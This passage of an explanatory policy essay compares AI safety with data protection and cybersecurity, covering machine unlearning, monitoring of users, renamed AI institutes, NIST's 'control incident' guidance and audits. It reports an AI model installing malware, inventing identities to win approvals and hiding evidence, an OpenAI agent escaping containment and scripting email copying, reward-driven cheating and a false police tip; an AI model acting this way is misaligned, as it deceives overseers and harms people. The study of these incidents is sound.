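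Waldman's *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* points out that most recent American privacy proposals combine individual rights with internal compliance. AI safety can readily adopt the internal compliance, but adopting the rights is a problem.

### Personal data and dangerous abilities

Data protection law applies to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person, and an organisation can usually tell whether a record qualifies. It is harder to tell when names have been removed. If the rental company replaces names with customer numbers and sends the file to an outside statistician, the company can still work out who customer 5117 is, but the statistician may not be able to. Lewis Silkin explains that under a recent European court ruling, the same file can be personal data for the company but not for the statistician. The Council wants to add a provision on this,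 but accounts of its effect conflict. Lewis Silkin says the definition of personal data would stay the same, while The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which draws on the campaign group noyb, says it would become narrower.

A dangerous ability is much harder to locate, because nobody can open a file of weights and find the part that helps people make weapons. Developers have to test for the ability, and if a test doesn't find it, the testers may just not have asked in the right way. The state laws therefore use stand-ins. They define catastrophic risk by its consequences and decide which models to cover by the amount of computation used in training. As a result, both laws exclude a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and cover a harmless one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶.

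Privacy law also ties data to the purpose it was collected for. If customers gave the rental company their addresses so that it could deliver cars, it can't pass them to a political campaign, and an auditor can compare the stated purpose with the actual use. A model's ability to find flaws in software has no such built-in purpose. A bank's security team can use it for defence and a criminal can use it for theft, with the same model weights. A rule about purposes can still govern the model's customers, for example by forbidding them to attack other people's systems, but it restricts how they use the ability without removing it from the model.

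A misaligned aim fits even less well. Nobody chose it, so it won't appear in any statement of purposes, and an auditor who compares the documents will find that they agree.

AI is also putting pressure on purpose checks within privacy law. According to The Paypers, the Council's text would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data to develop or run AI. Max Schrems, the lawyer who founded noyb, objects that this would make processing lawful because of the technology involved, whatever the purpose. He campaigns against the change, and negotiations continue, but what he describes would depart from how the GDPR usually works.

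Finally, data protection gives rights to the people whose data is used, even if they never dealt with the company using it. Someone whose old forum posts end up in a training set can in principle ask for a copy, object, complain to a regulator or sue for damages, because the data already includes them. Regulators depend heavily on such complaints to know where to look.

If a model helps somebody attack a power grid, the victims are whoever lives nearby. Nobody can identify them before the attack, and they have no reason to write to the developer. Afterwards, the RAISE Act gives them no right to sue for a violation, and under SB 53 only the attorney general can seek the penalty, though other laws may let them claim damages. Privacy regulators get early warning from complaints, but AI safety regulators would have to get it from other sources, such as employees, testers or the developer's own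 monitoring.

By Bartha's test, only some of the instruments of data protection carry over to AI safety. A fine works on an AI developer for the same reason it works on a rental company. A reporting deadline carries over if somebody can define an event that staff will recognise in time. Rights of access and objection rely on an identifiable person, and in AI safety there usually isn't one before the harm occurs.

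### Erasing a person from a trained model

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their data erased in certain circumstances, for example if the organisation no longer needs it or they withdraw the consent it relied on. Suppose a customer, Maria, asks the rental company to delete her bookings. If the company has no legal duty to keep them, an engineer runs one command that removes every row with her customer number. Backups take longer to clear, but after that, anyone with access to the database can search it for Maria and confirm that her records are gone.

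Suppose a developer trained a language model on text that included Maria's blog. The developer can delete its copy of the blog just as easily. But during training, each passage of the blog slightly changed a great many weights, and billions of other passages changed the same weights before and afterwards, so no group of weights can be identified as coming from Maria's blog alone.

The developer could retrain the model without her blog. That would certainly remove the blog's influence, but training a large model can cost many millions of dollars, and another request may arrive the next day. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper methods, which they call machine unlearning.

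Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed an unlearning method in 2021 that gives an exact result. The developer divides the training data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If Maria's blog is in part 7, only that model needs retraining, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. The saving shrinks as deletion requests accumulate. If 20 people's data is scattered at random over the 20 parts, the developer must retrain 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, of the models on average. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a severe handicap for language models because they need a lot of it.

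Most unlearning work on language models aims at an approximate result instead. The developer trains the finished model a little further to make it less likely to produce the unwanted material, while trying to preserve everything else. This takes little computation, but the material may remain in the model. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested models after applying unlearning methods meant to remove certain texts while preserving the models' other abilities. The models retained 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge on average. When the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits each, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83 per cent. Unlearning had changed many weights so little that they rounded to the same values as before. For example, if the only values available are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, a weight changed from 0.52 to 0.49 still rounds to 0.5.

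Even perfect removal might not give Maria what she wants. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues have argued that removing information from a model's training data doesn't guarantee that the model can't produce it. If other people's posts mention that Maria's sister runs a bakery in Valletta and that the two work together, a model may infer where Maria works even if it was never trained on her blog. A filter on the model's answers would remove nothing from the model, but it might protect her better in practice.

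Regulators disagree about how data protection law applies to trained models. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people's rights apply to its inputs and outputs but not to its weights. That December the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, held that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous and that authorities have to judge case by case. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, they might order it to delete part of the training data or, if necessary, the whole model.

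The European Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR contains a compromise for sensitive data, such as health records, that accidentally ends up in an AI model. The developer would have to remove the data or, if that took disproportionate effort, stop it from appearing in the model's output, which in software terms is a mitigation rather than a fix. According to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the Council wants additional safeguards for this part of the proposal.

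AI developers would like to use the same technique for safety, to make models forget how to make biological weapons. Their problem is harder, because Maria would probably be satisfied if ordinary users never saw her details, while a safety team has to assume that somebody will deliberately try to bring the knowledge back. Keeping models from learning it in the first place appears to work better. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts about dangerous biology out of the training data, and the resulting models were far harder to teach the subject later than models treated after training. This supports the old data protection principle that organisations shouldn't collect data they don't need. Filtering helps less with misalignment, because a tendency to cheat may come from how the developer rewarded the model rather than from any document that could be left out.

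### Reading what users write

AI safety and data protection also conflict in at least one case. Barak's preferred approach, detection rather than refusal, requires a developer to examine its users' requests, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts.

This difficulty arises when companies monitor their customers. OpenAI's proposal for SB 53 doesn't raise it, because the proposal concerns models in training and testing, where staff mostly read text that the models produced.

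Suppose the monitor in the imagined service, which raised 100,000 false alarms a day, also flags 90 of the 100 requests from people who want to do serious harm. Staff who checked every alarm would read about 1,100 innocent requests for each dangerous one they found. A second automated check could greatly reduce that number, but it would also miss some of the 90, and perhaps most of them if the two checks made the same mistakes. Errors can also have consequences outside the company, as Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the police showed.

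The GDPR permits such monitoring but requires the company to have a lawful basis, use only the data it needs and keep it no longer than necessary. The company would probably also need an impact assessment, because a system that evaluates people automatically and may lead to closed accounts or a call to the police is close to the cases on the Maltese regulator's list. A privacy officer would then assess the AI safety team's work.

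That assessment would be useful, because it might lead the company to have software do most of the reading, restrict which staff can open a flagged conversation and delete unflagged conversations after 30 days. But the procedure was designed to protect the users whose data is collected. Those users are identifiable and monitoring certainly intrudes on their privacy, while the people it might save are unknown and may never be in danger.

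Safety monitoring and data protection are hardest to reconcile over when to delete conversations. Someone planning an attack over six months can ask one harmless-looking question a week, and a monitor that covers only the last 30 days will see just four or five of them. Keeping everyone's conversations for six months would let the monitor see the whole series, but it would also leave all those private conversations on the company's servers for an intruder to steal.

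## How the comparisons have shaped public institutions and standards

A developer choosing between monitoring its users and deleting their conversations can look to governments and standards bodies for guidance. Much of that guidance comes from organisations that worked on cybersecurity or privacy before AI. In 2025 the British and American governments removed "safety" from the names of the institutes they had set up to test AI models.

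### The new names and the new remits

Britain's institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four things for it to test: abilities that could help criminals, effects on society such as bias and discrimination, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, including models that deceive their operators.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute gained a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child abuse. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's scientists, and would not focus on bias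 or freedom of speech. Of those two topics, only bias had been on the institute's 2023 list.

The announcement didn't mention loss of control, but ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He added that his department would deal with bias through other programmes.

The American institute opened inside NIST, the US standards agency. Its 2024 strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the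 centre would still test models under voluntary agreements with developers, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess the AI systems of America's adversaries, oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

Lutnick's list omits individual rights, and the statement uses the word "safety" only in the old name. The list mentions covert behaviour only by adversaries' AI systems. It does not obviously cover an American model that deceived its American developer, although the centre could still treat such a model as a security risk.

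Neither minister argued that AI is like ordinary software, so the announcements don't show that the comparison with cybersecurity caused the changes. But the announcements mostly emphasize the kind of danger security agencies are used to, in which someone hostile attacks or misuses a system.

The American centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". In official American documents, "super intelligence" therefore covers today's models as well as systems far more capable than any person.

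### Did the work change?

When Kyle announced the British institute's new name, he said its work wouldn't change, and except on bias, he seems to have been mostly right. The AI Safety Institute had begun testing models before their release by its third progress report, in 2024, and it continued under the new name. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a public report of December 2025 that drew on two years of tests. The institute had its old name for more than half of that time. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. The time the institute's staff needed to find a universal jailbreak had grown from minutes to several hours between generations of models.

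The institute also kept looking for bad behaviour that no attacker had caused. Its 2025 report found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, though only in tightly controlled experiments, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The signs were clearer in 2026. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that during one test, Anthropic's Mythos tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence, all without being told to. Under the intent-based definitions, this behaviour was a safety failure, although a security institute found it.

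The American centre is harder to judge, but it too has continued some earlier work. In October 2026 Scale AI published a test of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre, under a partnership announced four months before the 2025 renaming. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

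But the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials said the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or suppress findings to suit the AI industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. This turnover could have happened even if the centre had kept "safety" in its name. A legal basis might help it more than a different name would, and in June 2026 a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill to provide one, according to Roll Call's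 *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

People disagreed about the renamings from the start. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British institute, said its focus had always been on security. On the day Anthropic announced a separate agreement with the British government, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep working with the institute. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation thought the American centre would continue its core mission.

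The objectors paid more attention to what governments wanted from AI. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw the American change as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the research group AI Now Institute took the partnership with British defence scientists as a sign that the government was turning to AI in defence, and warned that the models' weaknesses would make them dangerous there. The British test results don't answer that objection, because an institute can test models well while other parts of the government put them to military use.

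### Frameworks built on one plan

NIST has published voluntary frameworks for cybersecurity, privacy and AI, and all three have the same structure. A "core" divides the work into broad functions, then categories, then short statements of what the organisation should achieve. Each organisation then draws up a "profile" listing the outcomes that matter to it. NIST (2024) describes the AI framework as a resource for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI.

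| | Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024) | Privacy Framework 1.0 (2020) | AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Functions** | Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond, Recover | Identify, Govern, Control, Communicate, Protect | Govern, Map, Measure, Manage |
| **What the organisation lists** | Its hardware, software and data | Its systems that process personal data | Its AI systems |
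| **Whom it mainly tries to protect** | Itself and those who depend on its systems | The people its data describes | Anyone an AI system might harm |

The borrowing between NIST's frameworks may have gone both ways. The first Cybersecurity Framework, published in 2014, had no Govern function. NIST added one in 2024, when its privacy and AI frameworks already had one.

The Measure function suits learned systems well. An engineer can often check a firewall rule by reading it, but has to run a model many times to estimate how often it misbehaves. However, the framework doesn't set an acceptable rate. A developer that finds deception in 6 per cent of test answers can record the rate, decide to tolerate it and still follow the framework. NIST could hardly have set one figure for everything from spam filters to programming agents, so developers have to look elsewhere for a limit.

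Recovery methods from cybersecurity are harder to apply to AI. After an attack on a database, staff can usually restore a copy from before the attack. If a model learned to cheat during training, restoring a copy of its weights saved after that point restores the cheating too. An earlier copy might not cheat, but someone would have to test it to find out, and it would lack any useful abilities the model had learned since.

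Two international standards resemble each other even more closely. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers AI. Both describe a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to control part of its work. Their main requirements come under the same seven headings: context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. A company following either standard assesses its risks, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The current security standard offers 93 controls to choose from and the AI standard 38. The AI standard also requires the company to assess how its systems could affect individuals and society, much as the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data.

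The shared headings save work for a company that already holds a security certificate, because it can extend its internal audit procedure and schedule of management reviews to AI. But an outside body that certifies the company examines how it is run, and doesn't certify that its models behave well.

Under both standards, a company that finds a failure has to look for the cause and consider how to stop it happening again. OpenAI did this when its model kept mentioning goblins, yet its next model mentioned them more often. A company in that position could truthfully record that it had found the cause and acted on it, but an auditor would need the test results to learn whether the behaviour had stopped.

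### An incident with no attacker

NIST's newest guidance is meant to address such differences directly. On 16 October 2026, NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It groups the practices into five stages (prepare, detect, respond, recover and report) and links them to particular parts of the Cybersecurity Framework.

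The agencies added a concept that the older framework lacked, the "control incident," in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the written or implied limits their operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of a control incident. The July intrusion was therefore a control incident at OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. Each company can use the label that suits its part of the work, and nobody has to decide whether a model can have intentions, which was the difficulty with the definitions that Lin and colleagues proposed.

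The definition also covers effects outside computing, such as an agent moving machinery or money without permission. It applies even if no harm results, whereas three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in California's and New York's laws require actual harm. The agencies also have a term for near misses. It would probably cover the OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to copy email but never ran them, if its behavior didn't already count as a full incident.

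However, responders may find the definition awkward to apply in the first hours. An event is primarily a control incident if the agent acted unprompted, but not if it obeyed an instruction that an adversary planted in a web page. Staff who have just discovered a deleted database can't tell which happened until they have searched everything the agent read. Either way, they will have to stop the agent and save its records.

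Several of the practices seem to have been written in response to what went wrong at OpenAI. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their set-up, check that their monitors work, and verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. OpenAI's repairs in early July held for less than two days. Strengthening containment alone would still leave a developer with a model that looks for ways out.

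NIST also plans to revise its general guidance on responding to security incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The plan grew out of a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes the workshop as covering both attacks on AI systems and harm that occurs without an attack.

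Participants described where the usual procedures fail. Security staff often contain an intruder by disconnecting the infected computer, but an agent may be working through a dozen online services at once, so staff have to cancel its credentials on all of them. Investigators like to reproduce a failure, but a model may respond differently the second time. Ordinary monitoring records network traffic and logins, which may look normal while an agent follows a planted instruction. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants also wanted records of the agents' reasoning. Somebody has to be able to interpret such records, too. In July, OpenAI's responders had the agents' messages but missed their significance.

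### An inquiry and an audit

All of this guidance is voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), by contrast, can compel companies to hand over documents and give testimony. In September 2026 an official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI laboratories. The FTC has policed privacy and data security for decades. The United States has no equivalent of the GDPR, so the agency has relied mostly on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

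The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices. If a company tells customers that it encrypts their data and doesn't, the FTC can call that deceptive. It could similarly compare an AI laboratory's public promises about testing with its internal messages. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. An AI agent that destroys people's bookings fits that definition fairly well, but a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe fits it badly, because an injury with those odds is hard to call likely, however large it would be.

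The FTC has also avoided the problem of erasing one person's data from a trained model. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face-recognition models it had developed from users' photographs, along with the photographs of users who had closed their accounts. Because whole models were deleted, nobody had to work out how each person's photographs had affected the weights. But the case depended on how the company had obtained and used the photographs. If a developer obtained its data properly but accidentally trained a model to cheat, the FTC would need another basis for its case, such as a false claim about safety.

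Illinois' SB 315 relies on another familiar tool, the annual independent audit. An auditor with access to a developer's records can check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, whether staff reviewed alerts, and how managers responded to warnings. At OpenAI, such an auditor might have found the emails in which two employees reportedly complained about poor monitoring. But the events that OpenAI's outside investigators studied lasted only 18 days, so auditors who visit once a year would be more likely to explain an escape like that one afterward than to stop it in progress.

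Privacy audits set a discouraging precedent for AI audits. A 2012 settlement with the FTC required Facebook to hire an outside assessor every two years. The accounting firm PwC assessed the two years to February 2017 and judged the company's privacy controls effective. During those two years, Facebook learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users without their permission, and this became a worldwide scandal in 2018. An audit can confirm that a company followed its procedures without revealing that those procedures failed.

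Choosing the auditor is another difficulty. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still depend on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they have selected. It proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Even an independent auditor would lack the agreed methods that accountants have for deciding whether figures are right. Accountants can check a company's cash against its bank statement, but there is no similar record of how often a model would deceive people in situations that nobody has tested.

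### AI as a national-security asset

Some people who accept all of these borrowed methods still worry about the word "security". They argue that once a government treats AI as a source of national power, it will want to keep the best models secret and stay ahead of its rivals. Developers will then face pressure to release systems sooner and tolerate more risk, and fewer outsiders will be able to check those systems. In their view, this would make accidents more likely, even though the policy was originally meant to protect.

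Events in 2026 support the claim about secrecy. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Earlier in the year, the US government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the September request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and that Anthropic didn't give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model.

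The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers because it wanted time to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. This resembles the coordinated disclosure of software flaws. But the British testers are also looking for flaws in the models themselves, so delaying their access delays the discovery of those flaws.

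There is less evidence that the security framing speeds up the race. Lutnick's list shows that competition is now part of the American centre's job, but governments and companies were competing over AI long before the institute was renamed. Supporters of secrecy also think it could slow rivals down. In October 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill under which NIST would help companies stop outsiders copying their models' abilities. One of them, George Whitesides, argued that each month of keeping China from stealing American progress is a month gained for building safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. That is true only if developers use the month to build safeguards, and they could instead use it to extend their lead.

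People who worry about the security framing often recall the encryption disputes of the 1990s. The American government feared that strong encryption would stop it from listening to criminals and foreign powers, so in 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip for secure telephones. Before each call, the chip would send a block of data from which officials could recover the call's key, using keys held by two government agencies. The receiving chip would reject the call unless the block had a valid checksum, but the checksum was only 16 bits long, so a random block would pass about once in 65,536 tries. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, then make an encrypted call that officials couldn't decrypt.

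The government also restricted exports of strong encryption, so American companies built weak versions for foreign customers. It relaxed most of these rules by 2000, but the weak option remained in much software. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick many browsers and websites, including American ones, into using keys that rented computers could break within hours.

Much of this history doesn't carry over to AI. The export rules did lasting damage because they put a weakness into software that everyone used, and anyone who found it could exploit it. A rule about who may test Mythos 5.1 adds no weakness to the model. The comparison would be much stronger if a government asked developers to build in secret access for its agencies.

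Blaze's discovery is the more useful part of the comparison. He worked outside the government and found the flaw by experimenting with a prototype, even though the cipher's design was classified. That is a good reason to let outsiders test AI models. However, the prototype gave Blaze no new power over other people's computers, while a model that is good at finding software flaws could give its testers that power. Governments therefore have a better reason for caution with such models than they had with encryption, though the reason is weaker when the tester is a close ally's institute.

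### What security agencies bring

The usual reply to the worry about secrecy is that some of the work requires security agencies. The British government argued in 2023, when its institute still had "safety" in its name, that only governments can run national security tests, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice would help somebody make a nerve agent, a tester has to know how to make one. A university or a charity can't easily hire people with that knowledge, and it shouldn't publish their test questions.

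The UK's AI Security Institute has moved closer to the intelligence agencies. In 2025 it appointed Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, as interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that the appointment would strengthen the institute's links with intelligence agencies. A 2024 agreement with Canada on the science of AI safety became a partnership on AI security in 2026, and the two countries will share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. Australia calls its own body an AI Safety Institute, but has still agreed to share research and staff with the British institute, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

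Security expertise has limits, though. A GCHQ veteran probably knows much more about how intruders get into a server than about why a faulty reward makes a model cheat. An institute that studies both problems needs to keep recruiting people who train models, but a government that thinks of AI risk mainly as crime and espionage may not see the need for them.

Access to models also depends on other governments. The British institute tests models under voluntary agreements with mostly American companies. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, but in September 2026 its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident that this would continue, but The Indian Express' *UK given access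 to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as adding that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

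## How the comparisons shape budgets, jobs and priorities

Britain's institute can test a model, but banks and AI laboratories decide for themselves how many people to employ to keep their systems safe. How people describe AI safety to these companies affects which department gets the money. A board that thinks of AI safety as a branch of data protection will probably assign it to the privacy office, which already has its own forms and priorities.

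### From compliance to expertise

Some people who work in both cybersecurity and AI safety see an opportunity in this. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Laws and standards make organisations budget for managing AI risks.
2. The budgets pay for training.
3. Training turns security and privacy staff into experts on AI.
4. Some of those experts go on to work on larger risks, such as misaligned AI.

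If this is right, a hospital's security manager could support AI safety work simply because they need help with an audit, without being persuaded that AI might one day escape human control.

One supporter founded an AI security company in Australia and found that most clients had little interest in long-term dangers from highly capable AI but would pay for help with privacy, compliance and their reputation. The company now advertises its course for security staff as help with those concerns, though it also covers misalignment. The founder reports that by the end, participants consistently say they are alarmed and want something done. However, the founder sells the training, and participants' alarm at the end of the course doesn't show what they did afterwards.

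The same founder noticed that cybersecurity professionals and AI safety researchers mean different things by "AI security". The professionals tend to mean using AI in attack or defence, securing their employer's AI tools, protecting laboratories from spies, or complying with rules. They leave out misaligned AI, mainly because their employers don't pay them to work on it. A course on the subject would not necessarily change what they are paid to do.

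Some large companies have taken the early steps the argument describes. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP and the AI governance company Credo AI, includes case studies of seven firms. At Mastercard, the privacy and data strategy teams worked together on GDPR compliance and realised early that AI would need rules too. In 2022 the company combined them into one AI governance programme, which employs data scientists as well as lawyers. IBM extended a programme for tracking privacy impact assessments to cover AI, and renamed its Chief Privacy Office the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology.

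TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, has gone further into testing. Any employee can join its "Purple Team", which attacks AI tools before release and looks for ways to fix the weaknesses it finds. But some of the models on TELUS's platform come from outside suppliers, and the team can't change how a supplier trained them.

According to IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report*, more than half of the people designing AI governance in a 2023 survey were building it on a privacy programme, and more than 40 per cent were using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. A privacy assessment is useful for a chatbot that might reveal a customer's medical history, but it wouldn't ordinarily lead anyone to test whether the chatbot behaves differently when it appears to be under observation. This makes it much easier to fund work on data leaks than work on misalignment.

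### Who gets the work, and how much money comes with it

The figures in the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* come from a survey that IAPP ran in spring 2024. More than 670 people in 45 countries responded, nearly two-thirds of them from organisations headquartered in North America. Since IAPP is an association for privacy professionals, the survey probably overrepresents them. It also covered AI governance, which is much broader than AI safety and includes policies, committees and legal compliance.

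Of those surveyed, 77 per cent said their organisation was working on AI governance. Six departments were the most common choices to lead it:

| Department in charge | Share of organisations | Share of these with an AI governance budget under $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | 66% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% | 66% |
| IT | 17% | 65% |
| Data governance | 10% | 48% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% | 61% |
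| Security | 5% | 71% |

Among organisations that use AI, the data protection comparison seems to have had more influence than the cybersecurity comparison on who does the work. Some of that difference must come from who IAPP surveyed. The budget figure for security departments is also rough, because 5 per cent of the sample is only about 33 organisations.

In the same survey, 64 per cent called their AI governance budget insufficient and 18 per cent called it sufficient. Organisations with more money were less dissatisfied, but 31 per cent of those with more than $5 million to spend still wanted more.

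The survey also suggests that budgets don't necessarily produce specialists. Only 10 of 671 respondents said their organisation would need no more people for AI governance in the coming year, and the average expected need was 9.8 people. Yet just 8 per cent of organisations were recruiting an AI governance professional. Most of the others presumably meant to give the work to people who already had another job.

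Other surveys found a similar pattern. In *Privacy Governance Report 2024*, Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer (2024) found that over 80 per cent of privacy professionals had taken on another responsibility alongside privacy. IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025) draws on a survey of more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries. According to *IAPP Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, a summary by the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, 36 per cent of respondents had AI responsibilities, and 98 per cent of those people also worked on privacy. A lawyer who works on AI part-time may learn to spot a bad supplier contract but is unlikely to learn how to test a model for deception.

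Compliance budgets can also shrink. ISACA (2026), a professional body for people who audit and secure computer systems, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its *State of Privacy 2026* report. The median privacy team shrank from eight people to five in a year, and half of respondents expected a smaller budget in the next 12 months. Part of the drop could come from different people answering each year, and some of the money may have moved to AI. Still, privacy laws remained in force, so a legal duty doesn't guarantee a growing team.

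IAPP and Credo AI nevertheless concluded that privacy departments and ethics and compliance departments were probably the best choices to lead AI governance. They based this on respondents' confidence that their organisation could comply with the EU's AI Act. Overall, 52 per cent were at least somewhat confident, compared with 67 per cent where the privacy department was in charge, 74 per cent where ethics and compliance was, and 36 per cent where IT was. But people who know the law well may be confident of complying with it without having safer systems, and many respondents were probably judging their own profession. Symbolic compliance of the kind Waldman described would also produce high confidence.

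In a newer survey, conducted between April and June 2025, the IAPP asked more than 600 people about privacy, AI and other digital risks together. Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025), in *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*, warn that managing these risks in separate departments may be "fundamentally inadequate" because the risks increasingly overlap.

Worldwide spending is harder to compare because the available figures count different things. In 2025 the research firm Gartner forecast about $240 billion in information security spending for 2026, a figure that covers security software, services and network protection bought by everyone from governments to small firms. Vendors use "AI security" to mean both protecting AI systems and using AI to protect other systems, so a total for it would mean little unless it separated the two.

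Nobody seems to publish a comparable total for AI safety research, much of which is done inside AI companies. Individual funding rounds give some idea of the scale. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research. That July, Britain's newly renamed AI Security Institute announced a £15 million alignment research fund. Each figure covers only one funding round, so comparing it with the size of a worldwide market would not give a meaningful ratio.

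Headcount estimates are a little easier to compare. ISC2, which certifies security professionals, estimated the world's cybersecurity workforce at about 5.5 million in 2024. Stephen McAleese, who has written several surveys of the AI safety field, estimated in 2025 that it had about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 others. He added up the estimated staff of AI safety organisations, so he will have missed people who do some AI safety work in other jobs.

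These numbers make the last step of the compliance argument more attractive than it first seems. Suppose 1,000 security staff take a course, 10 per cent move into specialist AI security jobs, and 5 per cent of those eventually work on misalignment. These rates are invented, but they would produce five people, or nearly 1 per cent of McAleese's 600. Employers would pay for the course, and the other 995 staff would learn something useful about prompt injection.

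The five would still need jobs. Supporters of the argument admit that many jobs on the largest risks are in research organisations and require backgrounds that few security staff have. More training without more suitable jobs could leave more people worried about the risks but unable to work on them.

### Safety staff wherever people use AI

Some people also argue that every organisation that uses AI needs its own safety staff, just as it needs its own security staff. They say a developer cannot finish making a model safe before customers receive it, because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

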